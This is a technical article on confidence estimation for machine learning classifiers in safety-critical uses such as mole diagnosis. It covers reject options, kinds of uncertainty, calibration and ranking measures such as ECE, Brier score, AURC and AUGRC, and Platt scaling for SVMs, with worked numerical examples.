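# Confidence estimation in machine learning classifiers for safety-critical use

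## Why a classifier should report how sure it is

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole, or "road" or "not road" for a patch of a camera image. In machine learning, a training procedure fits the classifier's rule to examples that people have already labelled, and the rule is then used to label new inputs. Confidence estimation adds a second output, an estimate of how likely each label is to be right. The idea is almost as old as automatic pattern recognition. In work published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a recogniser does better to give no answer. Interest has revived as classifiers have moved into medicine, vehicles and lending, where a wrong label can hurt someone.

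Fischer, Hammer and Wersing argue in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2018, first circulated in 2015) that in driver assistance and health care, information about certainty is almost as important as the label. When a classification is uncertain, doctors can order further tests or ask for an expert opinion, and an assistance system can switch itself off and return responsibility to the driver. They call what the user gains "classification security", meaning the certainty of a single classification, not protection against attackers. The term may come from the German *Sicherheit*, which covers both meanings. A classifier that leaves some inputs unlabelled can offer more of this security on the rest.

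### What comes out of a classifier

A classifier must at least output a label. Fischer (2016), in *Rejection and Online Learning with Prototype-based Classifiers in Adaptive Metrical Spaces*, notes that deterministic prototype-based classifiers, which compare an input with stored typical examples and copy the label of the nearest, give a label but no confidence. Most classifiers, however, compute more than a label. A model with a geometric boundary between classes computes the input's distance from that boundary. A neural network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and usually passes the logits through the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 1.9 for "benign" and 0.6 for "malignant" become 0.79 and 0.21. These numbers look like probabilities because they are positive and sum to one, but only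 testing can show whether they are calibrated, meaning that 79 out of 100 answers with a score of 0.79 are right.

A classifier's average accuracy does not show how reliable it is on a single case. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 patients because it never errs on 80 easy cases and is right half the time on the other 20. Its overall error rate is 10%, but no patient faces a 10% risk of error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same point about medical diagnosis, where a patient wants to know how reliable the test is in her own case.

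A confidence score is a number attached to one prediction, higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. It does not have to be a probability. Often the margin is enough, either the distance from the class boundary or the winning class's lead over the runner-up (0.58 for the mole above). Even a score that works as a probability describes a group of inputs, because any one mole is either malignant or not. The "79%" can be checked only against many inputs that received a similar score.

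### A small example

Suppose a network classifies ten photographs of moles, and a pathologist later determines the correct diagnoses. The confidence score for each photograph is the larger of the network's two softmax values.

| Case | Confidence score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right |
| 2 | 0.97 | right |
| 3 | 0.95 | right |
| 4 | 0.93 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.90 | right |
| 6 | 0.84 | right |
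| 7 | 0.79 | right |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.58 | right |
| 10 | 0.53 | wrong |

If the network answers every case, three answers in ten are wrong. A reject option lets it abstain when its score is too low. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes this option as a predictor, which supplies the label, paired with a rejector, which replaces the label with a special "no answer" symbol if the score is below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.75, the network answers cases 1 to 7. Its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, is 70%, and its selective risk, the error rate among the answered inputs, is one in seven, or about 14%. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) defines g(x) as 1 when the classifier answers input x and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is then the expected value of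 g, and selective risk is the expected value of loss times g, divided by the coverage.

The three rejected cases contain two errors and one right answer, which Fischer would count as two true rejects and one false reject. The false reject is one drawback of rejecting cases, since somebody must look at a mole that the network classified correctly.

A stricter threshold does not always help. At 0.92 the network answers only four cases and gets one wrong, so selective risk rises to 25%. The error is case 4, which has a higher confidence score than four correct answers. Only a threshold above 0.93 removes it, and that reduces coverage to 30%. The benefit of a reject option therefore depends on how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

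### Two reasons for doubt

Fischer and colleagues follow earlier work in separating two reasons for rejecting an input. An ambiguous input lies near a class boundary or where classes overlap, so more than one label is plausible, as with a mole that has some features of each class. An outlier is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because of noise or because it belongs to a class that nobody has labelled yet. If all the training photographs show adults' moles, a photograph of a carpet is an outlier, and a photograph of a child's mole may be one too.

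A score that detects inputs near the boundary between classes can miss inputs unlike the training data. A straight boundary extends into regions with no training data, so an outlier far from it gets a large margin. Softmax has a related defect because its values must sum to one over the known classes, which leaves no share for "none of these". Some systems therefore look for outliers separately. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a health-care model whose outlier detector withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training data. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues detect both kinds of input with one two-class method, which returns a set of acceptable labels. An empty set means that the input fits neither class well enough, and a set with both labels means that it fits both. The classifier answers only when the set holds exactly one label.

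More training data, the usual remedy in machine learning, often fails to resolve ambiguity. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons. First, the recorded features may not determine the class, so further examples only map the overlap more precisely. Second, the model may be too simple for the true boundary, as when a training procedure fits a straight line to classes that a curve separates. More data can help with outliers, provided it comes from the region where data were missing.

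Much of the literature uses a different pair of terms for this: aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process that generates the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the first with the toss of a coin and the second with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person may be equally unsure of both answers, but can look up only the second in a dictionary. A single probability cannot show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. For example, the probability of heads is one half for a coin known to be fair, and it is also one half for a coin whose bias is completely unknown, if every possible bias is treated as equally likely and averaged over.

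Ruggieri and Pugnana match ambiguity with aleatoric uncertainty and outliers with epistemic uncertainty. This works as a first approximation, but it fails when a straight line is fitted to classes with a curved boundary. Hendrickx and colleagues classify that case as ambiguity, while Hüllermeier and Waegeman count doubt about the right type of model as epistemic uncertainty.

Researchers have also questioned the usual textbook test, that epistemic uncertainty is the part more data can remove. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added, in which case part of the apparent randomness was due to a missing feature. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty holds only relative to a given set of features and models. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, observes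 that extra features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, raises the opposite objection to the test, that some epistemic uncertainty does not shrink with more data of the same kind. In Young's example, all the training data come from one region of input, region 0, where labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, region 1, every label equals the same hidden bit, 0 or 1, about which region 0 carries no information. A classifier that must label an input from region 1 faces one bit of uncertainty. None of it is chance, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label. More examples from region 0 would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single example from region 1 would remove it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only data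 from elsewhere can remove. The example is artificial, but a hospital that keeps adding data from adult patients to improve a classifier's answers for children may be in a similar position.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critique of the aleatoric–epistemic dichotomy, considers a learner left with two hypotheses, one giving an event probability 0 and the other probability 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the hypotheses disagree, but low if measured by how many remain. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the two terms are used for too many distinct quantities, and would start instead from the decision at hand and the loss from a wrong decision. This approach seems more useful for someone building a system. The terms are good enough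 as shorthand, but the practical question is whether another measurement or data from a different source would settle the case, or whether nothing obtainable in time would.

### What to do with a doubtful case

A classifier's confidence estimate is useful only if there is a better way to handle doubtful cases than answering them automatically. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the source of the uncertainty may not matter if a system must decide immediately. The argument for distinguishing between sources applies when the system can refuse to answer, wait or look for more information.

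In health care, it is usually possible to gather more information about a patient. If a mole looks ambiguous in a photograph, another photograph of the same kind adds little, but a biopsy provides information that the photograph lacks. Adding biopsy results to the classifier's inputs is harder, because a model with more inputs generally needs more data to fit. Uncertainty from having too little data would then replace some of the uncertainty from ambiguity. If a patient is unlike any in the training data, a further test may not help the model. An expert is the better choice in that case, if the expert has knowledge or information that the model does not.

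On the road, there are fewer alternatives and little time, and the driver may not be able to take back control. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) suggests that an autonomous vehicle in dense fog or heavy rain could instead slow down or stop safely. The vehicle then acts more cautiously but still makes the decision itself. Rabanser's other examples follow the medical pattern of passing the decision to a person: a radiologist reviews a tumour that the model cannot classify, and a human analyst takes over a borderline loan application.

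### Where the number comes from

Some classifiers model the probability of each class given the input, and use the probability of the winning class as the confidence score. This is convenient, but the score is meaningful as a probability only if the model is correct. Fischer and colleagues warn that it often isn't, because designers simplify their assumptions or choose prior probabilities that make the computation feasible. A softmax output has the same form and needs the same caution. According to Rabanser, the maximum softmax probability, the standard baseline score for neural networks, tends to be overconfident on ambiguous and unrecognisable inputs.

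With a deterministic model, the developer has to derive a confidence score from geometry, such as the input's distance to the decision boundary or to the nearest prototype. This score is easy to compute and can rank answers well, but its units are arbitrary. A distance of 2.3 can't be converted into a probability of error until someone compares distances with outcomes on labelled data. The same distance may also correspond to different risks in different parts of the input space.

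The remaining possibility is a separate estimator, a second model that uses the input, the first model's output or both to predict whether the first model is right. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of how the second model, the rejector, connects to the first, the predictor. A rejector that filters inputs before they reach the predictor works with any existing classifier and makes it easy to see why an input was rejected. But it has no access to the predictor's mistakes, and in practice developers use it almost only for outliers. A rejector that uses the predictor's output can also catch ambiguous inputs, but it is only as good as the confidence measure it receives. Training both as one model lets each adapt to the other, but the design is more difficult and their separate effects are hard to distinguish.

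### How the assessment can share the mistakes of the answer

A perfect rejector would compare each answer with the truth. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that the true relation between inputs and labels is unknown, so the rejector, like the classifier, must be an approximation learned from data. It usually learns from the same data as the classifier, or from data from the same source. This is the central difficulty of confidence estimation, and it affects all three kinds of score.

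Confident errors are easy to find. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test images that EfficientNet, an image-recognition network from 2019, misclassified as "typewriter keyboard" with a score of 83% and "stone wall" with 88%. They also show that considering only straight boundaries between classes can create certainty that the data don't justify. Every straight boundary that fits a small training set may put a new point in the same class, while some curved boundaries that fit the same data equally well put it in the other class.

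A common precaution is to use an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as a sign of doubt, but this has the same weakness. Young proves that under one idealised form of training, in which all members converge on the same predictor, their disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. In the accompanying experiments, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty did not change. When networks instead fit a single dataset exactly, their disagreement reflects the random values they started training from, and its size depends on a training setting. These results concern simplified models and do not establish how often ensembles mislead in practice, but they show that agreement does not prove an answer is safe.

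Developers address part of the problem with a calibration set, which is labelled data kept out of training and used to correct scores or set thresholds. Scores tuned on the training examples would seem more reliable than they are, because the classifier has already adapted to those examples. Held-out data remove this bias but not errors that run through the whole collection. Suppose the doctors who labelled an archive of photographs consistently labelled one rare type of malignant tumour as benign. The classifier learns to call it benign and gives that answer a high score. A separate estimator trained on the archive learns to treat the answer as correct, and the calibration set contains the same wrong label. Only a label from another source, such as a biopsy or the later course of the disease, would expose the error.

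## How to tell whether confidence values are any good

A developer can use held-out labelled data to check two separate properties of confidence scores. The scores are well calibrated if they match how often the classifier is right, so that 90% of the answers with a score of 0.90 are correct. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, and is good if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

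A classifier can be well calibrated but unable to separate its errors from its correct answers, or the reverse. In the earlier example, the network classified seven of ten mole photographs correctly. If it had scored every answer 0.70, it would have been perfectly calibrated on those ten, but no threshold could have separated the three errors from the rest. If it had instead scored each correct answer 0.60 and each wrong one 0.55, a threshold between the two values would have removed all the errors and no correct answers, although both values would be badly wrong as probabilities.

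Better calibration does not necessarily improve the ranking of cases by confidence. Squaring every score, for example, changes the values but not the order of the cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this with three networks on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The most widely used correction for overconfidence improved calibration on all three networks but hardly changed how well the scores separated errors from correct predictions.

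Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the use. To set a rejection threshold, a developer needs only a good ranking and some labelled data. A doctor who weighs a 5% chance of cancer against the burden of a biopsy needs the 5% to be accurate. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that people can act on calibrated predictions as though they were the best possible ones, but that calibration is a weaker property than giving each case its true probability. For example, a classifier that is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.70 is calibrated, even though it gives obvious and doubtful cases the same value.

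### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Evaluators check calibration by grouping predictions with similar scores into bins, because exact scores rarely repeat. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average score. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The evaluator takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

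ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose a classifier gives 60 answers a score of 0.95 and 40 answers a score of 0.70. Of the 60, 51 (85%) are right, so the gap is 0.10. Of the 40, 28 (70%) are right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The diagram, unlike the ECE, shows that all of the calibration error comes from the high-scoring answers, which a user is most likely to accept without checking.

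The usual form of ECE measures calibration only for the class that the classifier chose. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) distinguishes this from calibration for each class separately and from calibration of the whole list of probabilities, which is the hardest to estimate. If a classifier gives a mole scores of 0.6 for "benign", 0.3 for "melanoma" and 0.1 for "other", the usual ECE uses only the 0.6, but the doctor may care more about the 0.3.

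### How the bins distort the result

Wide bins can hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin. If 34 of the 40 answers at 0.70 in the example were right instead (85%), the classifier would be overconfident by 0.10 on one group and underconfident by 0.15 on the other. The ECE would be 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12 with two bins but zero with one bin, because the average score and the accuracy across all 100 answers are both 0.85. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that the same cancellation can happen inside any bin.

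Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because chance alone produces gaps when a bin holds few answers. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has ten answers in a bin, each with a 90% chance of being right, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.90 by about 0.07 on average. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about 0.008. ECE ignores the sign of the gaps, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a squared version of ECE, that the resulting bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of test cases.

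The placement of the bins also affects the ECE. Many networks give most answers a score close to 1, so if the bins have equal width, the lower bins can be almost empty. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this but can group together a wide range of low scores. ECEs of 0.02 in one publication and 0.04 in another may differ only because of such choices, and neither figure is very informative without the binning scheme and the size of the test set.

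An uninformative classifier can also get a lower ECE than one that gives the true probabilities. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider cases whose true probabilities lie between one third and two thirds. A predictor that gives every case its exact probability almost never repeats a value, so without binning, each case forms its own group with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, and the measured ECE is at least one third. If a predictor always answers 0.5, its measured ECE shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. They also show that binned ECE and the other established measures have the same weakness, because replacing all predictions with their average never makes the result worse. They propose a measure that splits the scores into two bins, squares the total error in each bin and averages the result over all possible split points. Its expected value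 is lowest only when the predictor gives the true probabilities.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss are older measures that need no bins. Lower is better for both. For a two-class problem, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence value and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The version for many classes adds up the squared differences over all classes. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true class.

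Here are the original 100 answers, 79 of them right, with three different sets of scores:

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 60 answers, 0.70 for 40 | 0.06 | 0.1665 | 0.540 |
| 0.79 for all 100 answers | 0 | 0.1659 | 0.514 |
| 0.85 for 60 answers, 0.70 for 40 | 0 | 0.1605 | 0.498 |

The last row is best because its scores are calibrated and also separate the safer group from the riskier one. The constant score of 0.79 is calibrated but ranks nothing. It still narrowly beats the original scores, because they lose more through overconfidence than they gain by separating the groups. A developer who saw only the Brier scores in the first two rows would think the two classifiers were nearly equal, and would not know that only the original scores contain a useful ranking or that their values need correcting.

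As the last row shows, neither measure falls to zero for a calibrated classifier, so neither is a test of calibration alone. They also penalise confident errors differently. The squared error of a single answer can't exceed 1, whereas a wrong answer adds 3.0 to the log-loss total at a score of 0.95, 6.9 at 0.999 and an infinite amount at 1. Evaluators therefore set a minimum probability. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of confidence scores for image classifiers, sets it at 10⁻¹⁵. Even so, one mislabelled test case with an extreme score can noticeably change the log loss of a small test set.

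### Measuring how well a score ranks

To test ranking, an evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident. Each confidence threshold accepts the answers from the top of the list down to that threshold, and plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, drew one for a network that classified 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, using the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score. The network misclassified about 29% of all the images and about 6% of the half it was most confident about.

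A smaller case shows how the summary measures work. Ten answers stand in order of confidence, with errors in places 3 and 9:

| Answers accepted | Last answer accepted | Selective risk | Accepted errors ÷ all ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| 4 | right | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | right | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | right | 0.143 | 0.1 |
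| 8 | right | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | right | 0.200 | 0.2 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks, which is 0.164 here. A lower AURC is better. If the predictions were ranked at random, the expected selective risk would equal the overall error rate at every coverage, so the expected AURC would be 0.20.

AURC depends on how many errors the classifier makes as well as on where they fall in the list. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the AURC of a perfect ordering, which puts every error below every right answer. With the two errors in places 9 and 10, selective risk stays at zero for the first eight answers and then rises to 1/9 and 2/10, so the average over all ten is 0.031. Subtracting this from the classifier's AURC gives an excess AURC, or e-AURC, of 0.133.

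In general, if the overall accuracy is a, the perfect-ordering bound is an accuracy of 1 at any coverage up to a, and a divided by the coverage beyond that. A real score usually falls short of this bound, because reaching it requires identifying which answers are wrong, and an ambiguous input doesn't contain enough information for that. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall to ambiguity in the data, a model too simple for the task, poor ordering, chance variation in a finite test set, and a remainder that covers incomplete training and distribution shift. They define the ordering part as the accuracy on the cases that are truly most likely to be right, minus the accuracy on the cases the score selected. Nobody knows those true probabilities on real data, and they acknowledge that the parts interact. A large e-AURC is therefore a reason to look for a better score, but it does not prove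 that one exists.

Another common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for errors, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 8 × 2 = 16 right-wrong pairs. Two right answers rank above the error in place 3 and seven rank above the error in place 9, so 9 of the 16 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.56. A random order would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect order would score 1.

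In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) added another measure, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Generalised risk, shown in the last column of the table, is accepted errors as a share of all inputs, including those the classifier rejected. Its average over the ten coverage levels is 0.10.

These areas depend on small choices in how they are calculated. The example's AUGRC is 0.10 when the points of the curve are averaged. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, draws straight lines between the points instead, which lowers it to 0.09. A random order scores 0.11 by averaging and 0.10 by Kuboyama's method, so comparing the example's 0.10 with a random baseline from a program that uses Kuboyama's method would wrongly suggest that the confidence score was useless. Pooling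 results can also change the area. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) evaluated five versions of a classifier on five parts of its data, and warns that the AURC of the pooled results can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate AURCs, because each version's scores had received a different correction.

### The objection to AURC

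If the two errors in the example move from places 3 and 9 to places 5 and 7, the AUROC is still 9/16 and the AUGRC is still 0.10, but the AURC improves from 0.164 to 0.132. If they move to places 2 and 10 instead, the AUROC and AUGRC are again unchanged, but the AURC worsens to 0.203, slightly worse than a random order.

The reason is the denominator of selective risk. Near the top of the list the classifier has accepted few answers, so one error makes up a large share of them, and that error stays in the count at every later coverage level. In a list of 10,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle. For AUGRC the ratio is 2. Traub and colleagues accept that selective risk is the right quantity to report to a patient whose case the system has already accepted. They object to averaging it over all thresholds, and set out five requirements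 for a measure that does average over thresholds:

1. Task alignment: the measure should respond both to the classifier's accuracy and to the quality of its ranking. AUROC for errors ignores accuracy, so a poor classifier whose many errors all have low scores gets a perfect result.
2. Monotonicity: if accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same, the result should improve. AURC and e-AURC can violate this. So can the Brier score and log loss, which also change with calibration.
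3. Interpretable ranking: the result should reflect how far the order is from the best one, as AUROC does by counting pairs. AURC and e-AURC fail because of the weight they put on the top of the list.
4. Flexibility in the score: the measure should work with any confidence score. The Brier score and log loss need probabilities, which rules out a distance or a separate estimator's raw output.
5. Flexibility in the error: the measure should allow errors of different kinds or sizes. AUROC for errors needs a plain division into right and wrong.

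AUGRC meets all five, though its inventors also wrote the list. Its link to the other quantities is simple. With accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

For the ten answers, the formula gives 0.4375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.09, which agrees with Kuboyama's method. The second term is the AUGRC that a perfect ordering would give, and the first is the amount that imperfect ranking adds. When several confidence scores are compared on the same classifier, a is fixed, so AUGRC and AUROC must rank them in the same order. The two measures can disagree only when accuracy differs.

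To see whether the choice of measure matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image data sets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The top three differed between the two rankings on five of the six data sets. Both rankings were stable across 500 random resamplings of each test set, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Tuning may explain some of them, since in the main comparison the researchers chose certain training settings separately for each measure.

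A few highly confident errors can determine which of two methods has the better AURC. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100, one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC, because a handful of its 446 errors were near the top of its confidence ranking. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may partly reflect mistakes in the test data.

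The benchmark shows that the measures disagree, and the argument for preferring AUGRC rests on the requirements. That argument is convincing for comparing methods in general. But if a system will answer only the tenth of cases it is most confident about, only errors among those cases matter. Its developer would do better to measure selective risk at 10% coverage than to use either average.

Comparisons of ranking also need more labels than comparisons of accuracy. If two classifiers give the same answer to a case, its true label can't change which of them is more accurate, but it can change which ranks cases better. In 108 comparisons on nine data sets, Kuboyama found that labels for the cases where the classifiers disagreed were always enough to identify the most accurate classifier, but never enough to identify the one with the lowest AUGRC. Choosing the best confidence score for pretrained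 image classifiers took between 68% and 91% of 10,000 labels.

### When one class is rare

Every measure so far can look good while the classifier fails on a rare class. Suppose 10 of 100 moles are malignant. The classifier finds 6 of them and also calls 5 benign moles malignant, so its accuracy is 91%. A confidence threshold then rejects 30 moles, 7 of them malignant. Of the 70 accepted moles, 67 are benign and all correctly labelled, and 3 are malignant, of which the classifier finds one. Accuracy on the accepted moles is higher, at 97%, but the share of malignant moles missed has also risen, from 4 in 10 to 2 in 3.

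*Precision and Recall Reject Curves* (Fischer and Wollstadt, 2023) addresses this by replacing accuracy with precision and recall. Precision is the share of "malignant" answers that are right, and recall is the share of malignant cases that the classifier labels malignant. A precision-reject curve and a recall-reject curve plot these against the share of accepted cases. In the example, precision rises from 6/11 to 1/1 as recall falls from 6/10 to 1/3.

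Fischer and Wollstadt tested the curves on prototype-based classifiers, using data that included 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 45 of them malignant. As the threshold rose, accuracy on the accepted cases increased while precision and recall declined. When the classifier accepted at least 80% of cases, the range they consider important, the precision curve stayed close to the accuracy curve and only the recall curve had a different shape. With only 45 malignant cases in the test set, few remain at low coverage, so that part of the curves is based on a handful of patients.

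Recall in these curves counts only accepted cases, so it can also mislead. In the mole example, recall dropped by almost half, yet the system wrongly cleared two patients with malignant moles instead of four, because other malignant cases fell below the threshold and went to a doctor. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the doctor does with those cases. A safety assessment should therefore also report generalised risk for the rare class, meaning the share of all malignant cases that the system accepted and missed. In this example, that is 2 of 10.

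### Choosing a measure

A system in use has one threshold or a few, and its users care about performance at those thresholds. For them, the most direct measures are selective risk at the chosen coverage and the coverage available at a tolerated risk. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports the second measure for a program that identifies molecules. Areas under curves are more useful earlier, for comparing scores or classifiers before choosing a threshold.

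| Practical question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a user take "90%" at face value? | Reliability diagram, with ECE as a summary | Binning scheme and answers per bin |
| Are the probabilities good overall? | Brier score or log loss | ECE and a ranking measure, to tell the causes apart |
| How often will accepted answers be wrong? | Selective risk at the planned threshold | Coverage, and the number of accepted test cases |
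| How many cases can the system answer at a tolerated error rate? | Coverage at that risk | The risk measured on fresh data |
| Which score ranks this classifier's answers best? | AUROC for errors | The number of errors in the test set |
| Which combination of classifier and score lets through the fewest errors across thresholds? | AUGRC | Accuracy, and the way of computing the area |
| How far is the ranking from perfect? | e-AURC, or the gap at each coverage | An estimate of how ambiguous the data are |
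| Does the system miss a rare, dangerous class? | Precision-reject and recall-reject curves | Accepted misses as a share of all cases of that class |

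## Confidence from margin-based classifiers

Support vector machines (SVMs) and learning vector quantization (LVQ) base their confidence scores on distances. An SVM measures how far an input lies from the boundary between two classes. LVQ compares how far the input lies from each of a few stored typical examples. Neither score is a probability, and the two can behave in opposite ways on inputs far from the training data.

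### Distance from an SVM's boundary

For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a linear SVM computes

f(x) = w·x + b

where x is the list of the input's features, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The input gets the label +1 if f is positive and −1 if f is negative. Many straight boundaries may separate the training examples, and SVM training chooses the one with the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples on either side. It also scales w and b so that f equals +1 and −1 at the two edges of the gap. An input with f = 2 is therefore twice as far from the boundary as the edge of the gap is.

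Most real classes overlap, so training allows some examples to fall inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary, at a penalty that the developer sets. These examples and those on the edge of the gap are the support vectors. They alone determine the boundary, so removing any other example and retraining would not move it.

An SVM can also draw a curved boundary by using a kernel, a function that measures the similarity between two inputs. It then computes f as a weighted sum of the similarities between the input and each support vector, plus the constant b. This f is no longer a distance in the original features, but developers use its sign and size in the same way.

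The size of f is enough to rank answers for a reject option, but a user who needs a probability has to convert it.

### Platt scaling

Platt, in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (1999), proposed converting f with an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid:

P(class +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

The developer fits A and B to labelled data. A is normally negative, so the probability rises with f. With A = −2 and B = 0, an input on the boundary gets a probability of 0.5, f = 1 gives 0.88, f = 2 gives 0.98 and f = −1 gives 0.12. In the examples that follow, +1 stands for "malignant".

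B shifts the curve sideways, which can make the label and the probability disagree. With A = −2 and B = 0.5, a mole with f = 0.1 is on the malignant side of the boundary but has a 43% probability of being malignant. B can also change the order of the confidence scores. A mole with f = 0.6 is malignant with probability 0.67, while one with f = −0.5 is benign with probability 0.82, although the second mole is closer to the boundary. A developer who applies the sigmoid has to decide whether the label should follow f or the probability, and should measure the ranking again.

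Fitting means choosing the A and B that give the lowest log loss. If the scores happen to separate the two classes perfectly, the ordinary log loss has no lowest point, because a steeper curve always fits the labels better and the probabilities head towards 0 and 1. Platt therefore replaced the labels 1 and 0 with softer targets:

target for class +1 = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2)

target for class −1 = 1 / (N₋ + 2)

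Here N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of examples in the two classes. With 10 malignant and 90 benign moles, the targets are 0.917 for malignant and 0.011 for benign. The rarer class reasonably gets the softer target, since ten cases are weak evidence for a probability close to 100%.

The scores for this fit should come from examples that the SVM did not train on. When training separates the classes completely, every training example lies on the correct side of the boundary at a distance of at least 1, so there are no errors to fit the sigmoid to. New moles can still fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Platt suggested either holding back 30% of the data for the sigmoid or using three-part cross-validation, which trains an SVM on two thirds of the data, scores the remaining third, and repeats until every example has a score from an SVM that was not trained on it. Cross-validation uses every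 example for both the SVM and the sigmoid, which matters when only ten moles are malignant. However, the scores come from three temporary SVMs, and the final SVM, trained on all the data, may produce slightly different ones.

A developer could instead train a kernel classifier to output probabilities from the start. Platt objected that such training no longer gives a sparse model, meaning one that keeps only some of the training examples. An SVM with a sigmoid applied to its output keeps only its support vectors.

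### Repairing the fit

The loss has only two unknowns, A and B, and Lin, Lin and Weng proved in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (2007) that it is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a false minimum. They also found several faults in Platt's published code. The loop that computed the loss used the same target for every example, the search rule was not guaranteed to reach the minimum, and the calculation could fail numerically.

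The breakdown comes from the limited precision of computer numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. With A = −64, B = 0 and f = 1, the probability p differs from 1 by about 10⁻²⁸. The computer stores p as exactly 1, so it calculates 1 − p as 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Platt's code used −200 instead. Large positive values of Af + B cause a different failure, because their exponential is too large to store.

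Lin and colleagues rearranged the formula so that 1 − p never appears and the exponential only ever receives zero or a negative number. For an example with target t, the loss is

- t(Af + B) + log(1 + exp(−Af − B)) if Af + B is at least 0
- (t − 1)(Af + B) + log(1 + exp(Af + B)) otherwise.

The worst remaining failure is a tiny number rounding to zero, which does little harm. Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to propose a step, also replaced the search. Each step is halved until it lowers the loss by enough. This version provably always converges to the best A and B.

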